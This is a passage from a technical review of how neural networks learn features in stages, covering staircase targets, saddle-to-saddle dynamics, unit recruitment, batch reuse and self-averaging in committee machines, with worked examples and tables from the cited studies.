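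Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or about d if L is 1, for all but a negligible set of coefficients. A single intermediate term can therefore greatly reduce the number of steps. For example, a product of 2k variables takes about d^(2k−1) steps on its own, but only about d^(k−1) if the target also contains the product of the first k.

A version of the conjecture has been proved for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets whose terms build on one another. The proof trains one layer at a time and artificially keeps the weights within bounds. It gives the expected plateau lengths only if the leaps grow during training and the step size changes between them. An experiment used ordinary training instead, with both layers learning at once and a constant step size. The target had 100 input variables and four terms: x₁ and the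 products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss.

A prerequisite fixes the order more firmly than a difference in signal strength does. In a linear network, all the modes grow from the first step, so the network can learn a weak mode first if that mode starts large enough. In the staircase, w₃ barely grows until w₁ and w₂ are large. With 10,000 inputs, the initial gradient of w₃ is about a ten-thousandth of its later value. A seed could remove this delay only by giving a unit large initial weights on the right inputs, which has a probability exponentially small in d. Changing the coefficients wouldn't easily remove the delay either, because the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ would have to be larger by a power of d.

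The order is less strict at the first step of the staircase. In about d log d steps, a network can learn x₁x₂ without first learning x₁, so a large coefficient on x₁x₂ could let it do so before x₁ has had much effect. Prerequisites also don't order every pair of terms. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄, learning x₁ helps with x₁x₂ and learning x₃ helps with x₃x₄, but whether x₁ or x₃ is learned first depends on their coefficients, or on the seed if the coefficients are nearly equal.

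### Predicting the order from a data matrix

The target's Hermite coefficients aren't given for real datasets. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict which features a network learns, and in what order, from a matrix that can be computed from the data. Their theory assumes that the layers learn one after another from very small weights, and that units in the same layer don't affect each other.

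Let z be the list of values a layer receives from the layer below, and let y be the label, shifted to average zero. The average of y·z gives one direction, which captures the linear correlation. The remaining directions come from a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of y·z_i·z_j. For the target y = x₁x₂, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of y·x₁ is zero, as in the linear theory. But the average of y·x₁·x₂ is 1, so the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1. Adding ½x₃x₄ to the target adds the eigenvalues ½ and −½.

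Early in training, a unit's weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow or shrink like e^(cλt). The number c is random and can have either sign, so some units amplify directions with positive eigenvalues and others amplify those with negative ones. The layer as a whole picks up directions in order of |λ|, largest first, so in the example it picks up x₁ and x₂ before x₃ and x₄.

The seed determines how each unit mixes the selected directions but has less influence on the directions themselves. Dandi and colleagues proved that, as the layers widen, the selected features approach a limit that doesn't depend on the random weights, if the features' eigenvalues are separated from the rest.

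The eigenvalues also affect how much data each feature needs. With few examples, chance correlations add noise to the matrix, and a direction can't be detected until this noise falls below its true correlation with the label. The noise shrinks roughly like 1/√n with n examples, so features with large eigenvalues can be detected in smaller datasets.

Depth adds another kind of prerequisite, because a complicated function of the input can be a simple function of the features in a lower layer. Dandi and colleagues built a target whose hidden features are quadratic in the input and whose output depends on a quadratic function of those features. With d inputs, methods that fit the input-output relation directly need on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, low-degree filtering recovered the hidden features, and then the target, with around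 d^2.5 examples.

They also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the task of telling animals from vehicles. In a three-layer version of their matrix method, individual features became stable close to the predicted sample sizes. This supports the noise calculation, but those features weren't learned by gradient descent. They also trained four-layer networks by gradient descent from eight random starts, and compared eight leading directions in each layer with the predicted features. The match improved in clear steps when the layers trained one at a time, but the steps disappeared when all the layers trained together, as they normally do. Since this test groups the eight directions together, it doesn't show whether gradient descent learned them in order of their eigenvalues.

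The theory also does not extend beyond quadratic features. For y = He₃(x₁) with Gaussian inputs, both the linear average and the matrix are zero in the first layer. Cubic correlations require a three-dimensional array, which is much harder to analyze than a matrix.

### Predicted and observed times for sixteen laws

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) tests predicted times more directly. Rydel trained networks on invented worlds in which relations connect entities. The network gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, and learns a fact such as "a stands in relation x to b" by making the displacement for x lead from a to b. In these worlds, following relation x and then relation y always leads to the same entity as following a third relation, z. The network is not given this rule, and it passes the test when it can apply z to pairs of entities withheld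 from training.

Each world contained 16 such laws of the same form, which differed in the number of entities involved and in how often the network saw the supporting facts. The training facts define a matrix, and its eigenvalues give the rates at which different combinations of positions and displacements approach their correct values. The network learns a law early if the law depends mainly on combinations with large eigenvalues. Rydel counted a law as learned when the network answered every withheld question about it correctly and had a small enough error in the positions at ten evaluations in a row.

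The experiment used 200 worlds for each of three network depths, giving 3,200 pairs of a law and a world per depth. The networks learned the law in every case.

| Layers | Median emergence time, fastest to slowest law (epochs) | Slowest ÷ fastest | R² of predicted times | Predictions within 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 to 21,438 | 5.4 | 1.0000 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 1,025 to 2,062 | 2.0 | 0.9979 | 99.9% |
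| 3 | 1,125 to 1,400 | 1.2 | 0.9793 | 98.8% |

An epoch is one pass through the training facts, and R² measures agreement on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. The predictions are extremely accurate, but they start from each network's own initial weights, so they show that the equations describe training correctly, not that the times can be predicted from the data alone. Rydel also chose the worlds during exploratory work so that the laws would emerge at different times. Even so, the differences shrank with depth, and at three layers the slowest law took only 1.2 times as long as the fastest. The networks were all linear, and the laws differed in their evidence rather than their complexity, so the experiment is closer to a test of the strongest-first rule than of Hermite degree.

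Rydel also found that missing data can create prerequisites. In a second experiment, the network saw relation z only between entities that had no connection through x and y, so the facts didn't determine how the three relations fit together. More training on the same facts changed little. Rydel then added one fact that linked the two sets of evidence. After another 2,000 epochs, networks with one, two and three layers answered 77, 100 and 100 percent of the withheld questions correctly. Copies that kept training without this fact answered 11, 3 and 3 percent correctly.

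### Reused examples and correlated inputs

The main objection to ordering terms by degree is that the calculation assumes fresh examples and independent inputs. Ben Arous and colleagues, and Abbe and colleagues, train the network on each example only once. In practice, many networks train on the same examples repeatedly, which can change the exponent.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) explains how training on the same example twice changes the gradient. The first step adds a small multiple of the example's input to each unit's weights, and the size of that multiple depends on the label y. When the example is used again, the unit's response to it therefore already depends on y. This makes the second gradient a nonlinear function of y, as if the network were training on y², y³ and other transformations of y as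 well as y itself.

For y = He₃(z), the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. Cubing the label therefore turns a degree-3 problem into a degree-1 problem. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest degree that any transformation of the label can reach, and *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends it to targets with several directions.

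*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences for training that takes two consecutive gradient steps on each example. The table gives the approximate number of examples needed with Gaussian inputs.

| Target | One step per example | Two steps per example |
|---|---|---|
| He₂(x₁) | d log d | d log d |
| He₃(x₁) | d² | d |
| He₄(x₁) | d³ | d log d |
| x₁ + He₃(x₂) | d for x₁, d² for x₂ | d for both |
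| x₁x₂x₃ | d² | d log d |

With reuse, He₃ takes slightly fewer examples than He₂, which reverses the order by degree. The order now depends on symmetry. If a target has the same value at z and −z, as He₂ and He₄ do, then so does every transformation of it, and none of them can correlate with z. He₃ doesn't have this symmetry. Symmetry adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of examples needed, so the large gaps between terms disappear. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong noise can make even targets with low exponents hard to learn efficiently.

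Even when training examples are reused, a network can depend on learning one term before another. If the label is only the sign of x₁x₂x₃, it has two possible values, so any transformation of it is a linear function of it and reuse doesn't help. Arnaboldi and colleagues confirmed that this target stays hard. When they added He₂(x₁), the network learned x₁ first and then used it to find the other two directions, with each stage taking about d log d examples. Adding He₄(x₁) instead also worked with reuse, though it would have helped little with fresh examples, so reuse changes which terms can serve as prerequisites.

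How much reusing data matters is less clear for networks that see most of their data only once or twice, as large language models do. Dandi and colleagues argue that real datasets contain many near-copies, so even a single pass should have a similar effect to reuse. This argument is informal, since their proof covers only independent Gaussian inputs.

Bardone and Goldt (2024) showed in *Sliding Down the Stairs* that correlations within the data can also shorten the search. In their task, one class of inputs is pure noise. The other has a different mean, a different variance along a direction u, and a non-Gaussian pattern along a direction v that is detectable only in higher-order statistics. When these signals were independent, a two-layer network learned the mean first, then the variance and finally the non-Gaussian pattern, with long plateaus between them. For a single unit trained without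 the difference in means, they proved that learning u takes about d log² d examples and learning v takes about d³.

When the random numbers that determine how much of u and v each input contains are correlated, the growth rate of the overlap with v gains a term proportional to the overlap with u. Both directions then take about d log² d examples to learn. In simulations with 128 inputs, the correlation made the two-layer network begin to use the non-Gaussian pattern after about 10⁴ steps instead of 10⁶, and the plateaus vanished. Unlike in a staircase, the network doesn't have to finish learning u before its overlap with v starts to grow.

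Bardone and Goldt saw a similar smooth progression on CIFAR-10, where a network learned the Gaussian statistics of the images and then the non-Gaussian ones without a plateau. It still learned the simpler statistics first, but with much less time between the two. When the time between learning two terms no longer grows with d, their order depends on the size of their coefficients, as it does for the modes of a linear network, and an unusual seed can reverse it more easily.

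## Networks recruit hidden units one at a time: saddles and symmetries

A linear network learns one mode per stage. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is one case of a pattern that comes from the architecture and appears with many kinds of data. A network with many hidden units first behaves like a network with one unit, then like one with two, and so on until it behaves like one with enough units to fit the data.

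They define a unit broadly. The definition covers any layer that adds up the contributions of H interchangeable parts:

v₁·φ(x; u₁) + v₂·φ(x; u₂) + … + v_H·φ(x; u_H)

Here u_i is the weights into unit i, v_i is the weights out of it, and φ is a function that all the units share. A unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image). Swapping the weights of two units leaves the sum unchanged, and the theory depends on this symmetry.

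Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the number of units it needs. In a linear network, this number is the rank. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, each extra unit can add a kink to the function. Attention layers become more complex by using more heads.

### A small network's solution inside a larger one

A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient flow stays there. Suppose we train a network with one hidden unit until its loss stops falling, at u = 1 and v = 2. One unit is too few for the task, so the network still makes errors, but the gradients for u and v are zero.

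We can now add a second unit with the same input weight, u = 1, and split the output weight between the two units as 1.5 and 0.5. The network still computes the same function, so its error on every example is unchanged. The gradient for each output weight depends only on these errors and on φ(x; 1), so it is still zero. The gradient for each input weight is the old gradient multiplied by the unit's share of the output weight, three quarters or one quarter, so it is also zero. The larger network is therefore at a fixed point too, although with other weights it could fit the data better.

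The second unit's weights could also all be zero, provided that φ outputs zero for zero input. Its output weight then has no gradient because the unit outputs zero, and its input weight has none because the output weight is zero. Fukumizu and Amari discovered both constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add one for ReLU units, where the second unit can be a rescaled copy of the first, and one for linear units, where a new unit can be any mixture of the existing ones. All these constructions also work layer by layer in deep networks.

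An embedded fixed point can be a saddle or a local minimum of the larger network. It is always a saddle in deep linear networks, and under mild conditions it is also a saddle in other architectures. A wide network therefore usually has saddles where it computes the best one-unit function, the best two-unit function, and so on. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, training visited saddles with units that were zero, rescaled copies or mixtures, but never saddles with the arbitrary split from the first example.

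### Equal units stay equal

For training to visit the saddles in order of size, there must also be routes from each saddle to the next. Invariant manifolds provide these routes. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is inside.

For example, suppose a network with two hidden units learns the same task as the two-weight network, where the right output is x. Both units start with u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, so the network outputs 0.04x and the remaining error is 0.96. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves both units to u = 0.119 and v = 0.210. The units receive identical gradients at every step, so they stay equal. On any task, two identical units can only compute what a single unit with twice the output weight could.

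Other relations between units persist in the same way. A unit whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero, two ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional, and linear units keep any linear relation between their weights. Each relation lowers the effective number of units by one. If training is at a saddle with one effective unit and a small push breaks exactly one relation, the network then has two effective units. Its weights move along the manifold of networks with two effective units until they reach a fixed point on it, which is either the next saddle or a solution.

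Random initial weights don't satisfy any of these relations exactly. The stages appear only if early training brings the weights close to one of the manifolds before the weights grow large. The architecture also does not determine which feature the network learns first, since a linear network has a one-unit saddle for every mode in the data. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that bring the weights close to a manifold, and the seed has a different role in each.

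### Linear layers: the data separate directions

In linear networks, the mechanism is the same one that produces the strongest-first rule. All the units turn towards the strongest mode while their weights are still small. This makes their weights nearly proportional to one another, which puts the network close to a manifold where it has one effective unit. Near the next saddle, the same happens with the modes the network hasn't learned yet. Zhang and colleagues call this mechanism a separation between directions.

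The seed determines how the units split each mode, but it rarely changes the order in which the network learns the modes. If several modes tie exactly for the largest singular value, they grow together, and the network gains several effective units in one stage.

### Quadratic layers: the initial weights separate units

The output of other layers is quadratic in their input weights. The simplest example is a unit that squares its weighted input to give v·(u·x)². Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, is another example, because the output of each head contains the product of its key and query weights, multiplied by its value weights. The key and query weights control how much each position in the input contributes to the output.

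When all the weights are small, the gradient for v is quadratic in u, and the gradient for u contains the product of u and v. If u and v are about equal, both equations reduce, up to constants, to

dv/dt = v².

The larger v is, the faster it grows, even in relative terms. To solve the equation, consider 1/v. Its derivative is −(1/v²)·(dv/dt) = −1, so 1/v falls at a constant rate whatever its starting value, and

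v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

This becomes infinite at t = 1/v(0). In the real network, growth slows once the unit is large enough to reduce the error, so the formula applies only until v reaches about 1. The table compares two units that start at 0.010 and 0.008.

| Time | First unit | Second unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 3.5 |
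| 99 | 1.0 | 0.038 | 26 |

Under linear growth, dv/dt = v, the ratio of the two weights would stay at 1.25, and the second unit would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. Under quadratic growth, the difference in 1/v between the units stays at 25, so the second unit, which started with the smaller weight, is only at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. Making both starting weights a hundred times smaller raises the difference to 2,500, and the second unit is only at 0.0004 when the first reaches 1.

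Zhang and colleagues extended this argument to the full early equations, with Gaussian initial weights and data that favor both positive and negative output weights. When one unit's weights reach order one, those of all the others are still of order ε. Because of this separation between units, the network is then close to a manifold with one effective unit. After the network reaches the next saddle, the same process repeats among the remaining units.

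The seed therefore determines which unit grows first. It also affects the timing more than in a linear network, because halving the largest starting weight doubles the length of the plateau instead of adding a fixed delay. But the data still constrain what the unit learns, because its weights grow faster along directions with a stronger signal. If the component along the strongest direction grows a hundredfold, a component with half the signal strength grows only tenfold. By the time the first unit is large, it has mostly turned towards the strongest direction.

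The seed has more influence when two features need output weights of opposite signs. For squaring units, a positive output weight v amplifies directions in which the label correlates positively with the squared input, and a negative v amplifies directions in which the correlation is negative. Units with different signs can then grow towards different features at the same time, each taking roughly 1/(signal strength × starting size). If the signal strengths are 4 and 2, a unit on the weaker feature can finish first by starting a little more than twice as large. In the linear network with the same two strengths, the weaker mode's weights would have to start a thousand times larger than the stronger mode's.

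Zhang and colleagues predict which mechanism applies to another activation function by expanding the unit's output for small weights and finding the first nonzero term. The function z·tanh(z) is nearly z² for small z, and in their simulation a network with this activation function recruited its units one at a time. They conjecture that higher powers separate units at least as strongly as squares do, and one simulation with cubic units was consistent with this. For ReLU units, which are linear on each side of the kink, they expect a separation between directions. But the expansion covers only the first escape from a saddle, and tanh units, which start out almost linear, don't keep proportional weights once they have grown.

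### Tests of width, singular values and initialization

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on a two-layer linear network and a linear attention model. The attention model learned to do regression from examples in its input. Each input listed points x with their values y, followed by a new x whose y the model had to predict. The linear rule connecting x and y changed from input to input. In both models, three signal strengths followed a power law, proportional to 1, 2^(−a) and 3^(−a), and always summed to 1.

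Extra hidden units barely change a linear network's loss curve, but extra heads shortened the attention model's plateaus. More heads mean more random draws of the starting weights, so the largest ones lie closer together and the next head to grow is not as far behind. The effect is strong enough that Zhang and colleagues used only 10 units to demonstrate quadratic networks and linear attention, and 50 for the other architectures.

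Lowering the exponent a, which brings the signal strengths closer together, shortened the plateaus in both models. At a = 0, where all three strengths are equal, the linear network had only its initial plateau and then learned all three modes at once. The attention model still had several plateaus because its heads continued to grow at different times. With equal strengths, the data don't favor any direction, so the initial weights must determine which one each head learns. Two runs could therefore have similar staircase-shaped loss curves but learn different directions at each step.

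Larger random weights shorten the plateaus, but Zhang and colleagues found that the structure of the initial weights also matters. A linear network could start with large weights and still learn in stages if those weights had low rank apart from a small perturbation. Such a network starts close to an invariant manifold and far from any saddle. Its loss fell exponentially at first, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. When the initial rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell quickly without any plateau, although the network still found a low-rank solution. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is in the lazy regime.

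The predictions also held approximately on real images. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The loss fell in two abrupt drops, and a new singular value of the first-layer weights grew at each drop. The plateau between the drops was longer for the harder pair, 3 and 5, than for 0 and 1. The linear theory predicts this difference because a smaller singular value in the
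data makes the plateau longer, and the value that governs it is 1.38 for 3 and 5 and 3.90 for 0 and 1.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Alternating Gradient Flows, the source of Kunin and colleagues' rule for linear networks, describes the recruitment of units as an algorithm. For two-layer networks that start from small weights, the algorithm predicts the order and timing of the stages and the loss at each plateau. At any moment, each unit is either dormant, with weights near zero, or active.

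The algorithm measures how useful a dormant unit could be by its utility U. This is the average product of the network's remaining error and the unit's output, with the unit's weights rescaled to a total length of 1. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. All the units start dormant, so the remaining error is the whole target.
2. Each dormant unit turns towards directions with higher utility and adds up its utility over time. Dormant units don't affect one another, because their outputs are too small to change the error.
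3. The first unit whose running total reaches its threshold becomes active.
4. The active units minimize the loss together. An active unit whose weights return to zero in the process becomes dormant again.
5. The algorithm recomputes the error, and the remaining dormant units continue from their current sizes and directions. It stops when no dormant units remain or the loss has reached a local minimum.

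The threshold comes from the growth of a unit's size r, the length of its weight vector:

dr/dt = κ·U·r^(κ−1)

Here κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the unit's output, which is 2 for a linear unit and 3 for a quadratic one. A unit activates when r reaches 1. Solving the equation shows that this happens when the running total of κU reaches ln(1/r(0)) for a linear unit, or 1/r(0) − 1 for a quadratic one. For a starting size r(0) of 0.01, these thresholds are 4.6 and 99. Halving the starting size raises them to 5.3 and 199.

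The utility depends on the data, while each unit's starting size and direction depend on the seed. For linear units, the effect of the starting direction vanishes as the initial weights are made smaller, because the units finish turning long before they activate. Kunin and colleagues showed that this happens only when κ = 2. With quadratic units, turning takes up a fixed share of the time before activation, however small the initial weights are, so a unit that starts in a good direction keeps its advantage.

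Their analysis of linear attention shows how data and seed can have separate roles. On the same kind of regression task, a head's utility is highest when its key and query weights point along the highest-variance input direction that no active head has learned. A head that points along a lower-variance direction can always raise its utility by turning towards a higher-variance one. The model therefore learns the directions in decreasing order of variance, and the initial weights determine which head learns each one. In simulations, the algorithm closely approximated the training curves.

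### Three frequencies in a quadratic network

Kunin and colleagues also applied the algorithm to modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. With p = 20, for example, 13 + 15 gives 8. They encoded each number by taking a template, a list of 20 values, and shifting it cyclically by that number of places. The network received the shifted templates for the two numbers and had to output the shifted template for their sum.

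The template was the sum of three cosine waves, which completed one, three and five cycles over the 20 places. Their Fourier amplitudes were 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 hidden units. Each unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs, squared it and multiplied the result by a vector of output weights.

The network learned the three waves one at a time, from largest amplitude to smallest, so its early output resembled a single smooth wave. By the end of training, the hidden units had formed groups, each tuned to one frequency, and units within a group had different phases. According to the theory, learning a frequency with amplitude A lowers the loss by A²/p, so the loss should start at 6.56 and plateau at 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. The algorithm closely matched the training curves when it started from the same initial weights.

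Although this is a quadratic layer, so its initial weights separate the units, the frequencies appeared in the order set by the data because their utilities differ so much. The template appears in both inputs and in the output, so a frequency's utility is proportional to the cube of its amplitude A, and halving the amplitude makes the utility eight times smaller. While the weights are small, each frequency also grows separately inside each unit. If r is the size of a unit's weights on one frequency, and the phases match, then dr/dt is proportional to A³·r², so the waiting time is proportional to 1/(A³·r(0)).

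The second frequency would appear before the first only if some unit's initial weights on it were about eight times larger than the best-placed unit's weights on the first. Random weights should rarely differ that much when 18 units compete for each frequency. The seed still determines which units carry a frequency and how long it takes to appear. If the frequencies had equal amplitudes, the eightfold advantage would disappear and the initial weights would determine the order as well.

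The initial weights may also influence individual units more than Kunin and colleagues suggest. They state that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum of the utility, so almost every unit would eventually turn towards it. Their own formula appears to contradict this. The utility has one term per frequency, and each term is a product of three weights. If a unit has all its weight on a weaker frequency, moving a small amount δ to the strongest gains utility proportional to δ³ and loses utility proportional to δ². The loss is larger when δ is small, so the unit doesn't move. A few units could therefore settle on a weaker frequency from the beginning and stay there while the units on the strongest frequency activate.

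The theory of the plateaus also assumes that a group of at least six units activates together for each frequency, whereas the algorithm activates one unit at a time. The formula for the waiting times gives only lower bounds, because it treats the units as turning instantly. The experiment follows only one network, so it can't show how often a different seed would change the order.

### Deep ReLU networks

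Zhang and colleagues' analysis of how small weights grow covers two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deeper networks leave the saddle at zero. The usual methods for finding the way out of a saddle use the curvature of the loss, which isn't defined at the origin because a ReLU has a kink there. Bantzis and colleagues instead looked for escape directions, each with a speed, in which all the weights grow together and keep their relative sizes.

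They proved that, in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are approximately rank one. Beyond a certain depth, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix exceeds all the others by a factor of at least a constant times ℓ^(1/4). This lower bound grows slowly, only doubling from layer 16 to layer 256. The ReLUs in these layers also have little effect, because nearly all the values that reach them are positive. A deep ReLU network that escapes in this direction therefore starts by passing little more than one feature through its later layers.

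The early layers can be more complicated. In one example, eight points are evenly spaced on a circle and their targets alternate between +1 and −1. A single ReLU unit aimed at one of the points outputs 1 there and 0.71 at each of the two neighbours, which have the opposite target. The sum of its outputs times the targets is 1 − 1.41 = −0.41 if that point's target is +1, and 0.41 if it is −1, so the escape speed is 0.41. A three-layer network can escape faster by using four units in its first layer to compute |x₁| − |x₂|. This is positive at only two opposite points, which have the same target, and the next ReLU removes the negative values. The speed is then 0.5, and the first weight matrix has rank two.

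In simulations, only some training runs found the faster direction, and wider networks found it more often. So in a narrow network, the seed can affect even the first feature. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that very wide networks reliably find the fastest direction, because some group of units is likely to start close to it. But finding it is computationally hard even for shallow networks, and the required width may grow exponentially in the worst case.

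If two seeds do approach the same escape direction, their training should also be similar afterwards. For networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* summarizes a proof that all sufficiently small initializations that approach one such direction take nearly the same path to the next saddle. The proof requires the direction to satisfy a further condition on its curvature. The paper also proves that, near that saddle, the small weights stay small for a long time while they settle into a new direction, much as they did near zero. In experiments, the network then escaped and approached another saddle, and the units that had stayed small remained small on the way there, but the paper doesn't prove this.

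Bantzis and colleagues saw a similar progression in a six-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in the last three, and a second emerged towards the end of training. They conjecture that the number of features passing through the network's narrowest point increases from one saddle to the next. To prove this, they would need to show that the later layers remain nearly rank one until the network reaches the second saddle. In linear networks, weights that are exactly rank one and balanced stay that way under gradient flow, but the ReLU layers are only approximately rank one and satisfy a weaker form of balance.

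A deep network may not have to use all its layers at once. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, and found that they learned faster when the connections bypassed more layers. The weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew, so the network behaved like a shallower one. They suggest that such networks might become more complex by recruiting whole layers as well as units, but they have no theory of which layer a network recruits next.

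Even for two-layer networks, the argument for the full sequence of saddles is mostly heuristic. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how close the weights must be to an invariant manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away. They also leave open whether the current saddle is enough to predict the next one. In diagonal linear networks it isn't, because Pesme and Flammarion's running totals carry over from earlier stages. Predicting the next saddle in other networks would probably also require tracking the progress of the dormant units, as Alternating Gradient Flows does.

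## Randomness averages out in high dimensions

A hidden unit with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 weights, and the seed sets the starting value of each. But the loss can depend on just a few averages over these weights, and an average over many random numbers varies little from one draw to the next. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its fluctuations between runs vanish as the system grows.

If the averages that govern training are self-averaging, runs with different seeds should follow nearly the same learning curve, reaching the same stages at the same times and not just in the same order. Physicists have worked this out in most detail for one simple kind of network. There it holds only partly, because the time at which the hidden units begin to learn different features still depends on the seed, however many inputs the network has.

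### The committee machine

In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analyzed how one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Both are soft committee machines, which have N inputs, one hidden layer with an S-shaped activation function g, and an output that adds up the hidden units. Training adjusts only the weights into the hidden units. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and every step uses a fresh example.

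Write J_i for the weight vector of student unit i, and B_n for the weight vector of teacher unit n. The teacher's vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two sets of numbers summarize the student:

R_in = J_i · B_n

Q_ik = J_i · J_k

R_in is the overlap between student unit i and teacher unit n. Q_ik is the overlap between student units i and k, which is the squared length of the unit's weight vector when i = k.

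The loss on new examples depends on the student's weights only through R and Q. Computing it requires the distribution of the weighted sums a_i = J_i · x and b_n = B_n · x over random inputs x. For large N these sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so the averages of their products determine the whole distribution. The average of a_i·b_n is R_in, and the average of a_i·a_k is Q_ik. With three hidden units in each network, there are nine values of R and six of Q, and these fifteen numbers determine the loss whether the student has 300 weights or three million.

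### Why the overlaps barely fluctuate

After each example, gradient descent changes the student's weights like this:

J_i → J_i + (η/N) · δ_i · x

Here δ_i is the student's error on the example, multiplied by the slope of g at a_i. Taking the inner product with B_n gives the change in the overlap:

R_in → R_in + (η/N) · δ_i · b_n

The input has N components, but it now appears only through b_n and δ_i, which are of order one for any N. A single example therefore changes an overlap by only about 1/N.

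Over N examples, the average parts of these changes add up to a total of order one. The random parts have different signs and mostly cancel, leaving about √N · (1/N) = 1/√N. So with 10,000 inputs, an overlap can move by about 1 with a random error of about 0.01.

If t is the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps of a very large network follow the equations

dR_in/dt = η⟨δ_i·b_n⟩

dQ_ik/dt = η⟨δ_i·a_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k·a_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i·δ_k⟩

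where the angle brackets are averages over examples. These averages depend only on R, Q and the teacher, so the equations contain no random numbers and need no further information about the weights. The η² term is what remains of the noise. Each example adds a small vector in a nearly random direction to the student's weights, and although the directions are unpredictable, the squared lengths add up at a predictable rate.

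### What is proved, and for how long

Saad and Solla assumed that the random errors vanish. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, proved this under certain conditions. The right-hand sides of the equations have to vary smoothly near the predicted path, and the changes from single examples must not be too large on average. As N grows, the average change per step has to approach the one in the equations and, most importantly for comparing seeds, the initial overlaps have to approach a common value.

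They then bounded the average squared distance between a run's overlaps and the predicted path:

distance² ≤ 4(1/N + l² + h²) · e^(4At)

Here l bounds the distance between the run's initial overlaps and the common starting value, h bounds the error in the averaged equations at finite N, and A is a constant. At any fixed time t, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as N grows. Reents and Urbanczik state that the conditions hold for Saad and Solla's networks with Gaussian inputs, provided the initial weights aren't zero.

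Reents and Urbanczik also show how self-averaging can fail when the student's weights start at zero. They use a perceptron, a single unit that outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. Half of its training examples are Gaussian, and the other half are a fixed vector that points along the teacher's weights. If the fixed vector comes first, the student has the right direction after one step and never changes again. If a Gaussian example comes first, the student learns gradually. Each case has a probability of one half regardless of the number of inputs, so adding inputs doesn't reduce the influence of the first example. They admit that the example is contrived, but it shows why self-averaging needs a condition on the starting weights.

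Random initial weights easily meet the condition, because their overlaps are about 1/√N, so all seeds start close to R = 0. But the exponential factor in the bound grows to N by about t = ln N/(4A). It then cancels the 1/N in front, and the bound no longer guarantees that two runs stay close. Training may still be under way at that point, because a committee machine can spend a time proportional to ln N on a plateau.

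### The specialization plateau

Saad and Solla solved the equations for a student and a teacher with three hidden units each. The student's units quickly became alike. Each had the same overlap with all three teacher units, so its weight vector was approximately

J_i = 0.26 · (B₁ + B₂ + B₃).

At this point, the generalization error is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. The units have therefore learned most of the function together, although none has learned a feature of its own. The error then stays almost constant for a long time. At ordinary learning rates it is slightly above 0.02, because each unit also has a random component perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors.

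The plateau ends with specialization, when each student unit begins to match a particular teacher unit. To see how this starts, suppose that a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit is larger than the plateau value by a small amount r, and that its overlaps with the other K − 1 are smaller by r/(K − 1). Saad and Solla linearized their equations around the plateau and found that r grows exponentially:

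r(t) = r(0)·e^(μt), with μ = η/τ and τ = (π/2K)·√(2K − 1)·(2K + 1)^(3/2)

For K = 3, τ is 21.7, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives μ = 0.0046. To first order, r does not affect the loss, so the asymmetry can grow a hundredfold during the plateau without visibly changing the learning curve.

The initial asymmetry comes from the random weights, so we can write r(0) = c/√N, where c is a random number of order one. Setting r(t) to 1 and solving for t gives the approximate length of the plateau:

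t = (1/2μ)·ln N − (1/μ)·ln c

The first term is the same for every seed. The second is a random shift that doesn't contain N, so it doesn't vanish in larger networks. The table shows the result for K = 3 and η = 0.1, leaving out a constant that all runs share.

| Inputs N | Plateau if c = 2 | Plateau if c = 1 | Plateau if c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350 | 500 | 650 |
| 10,000 | 850 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
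| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 1,500 | 1,650 |

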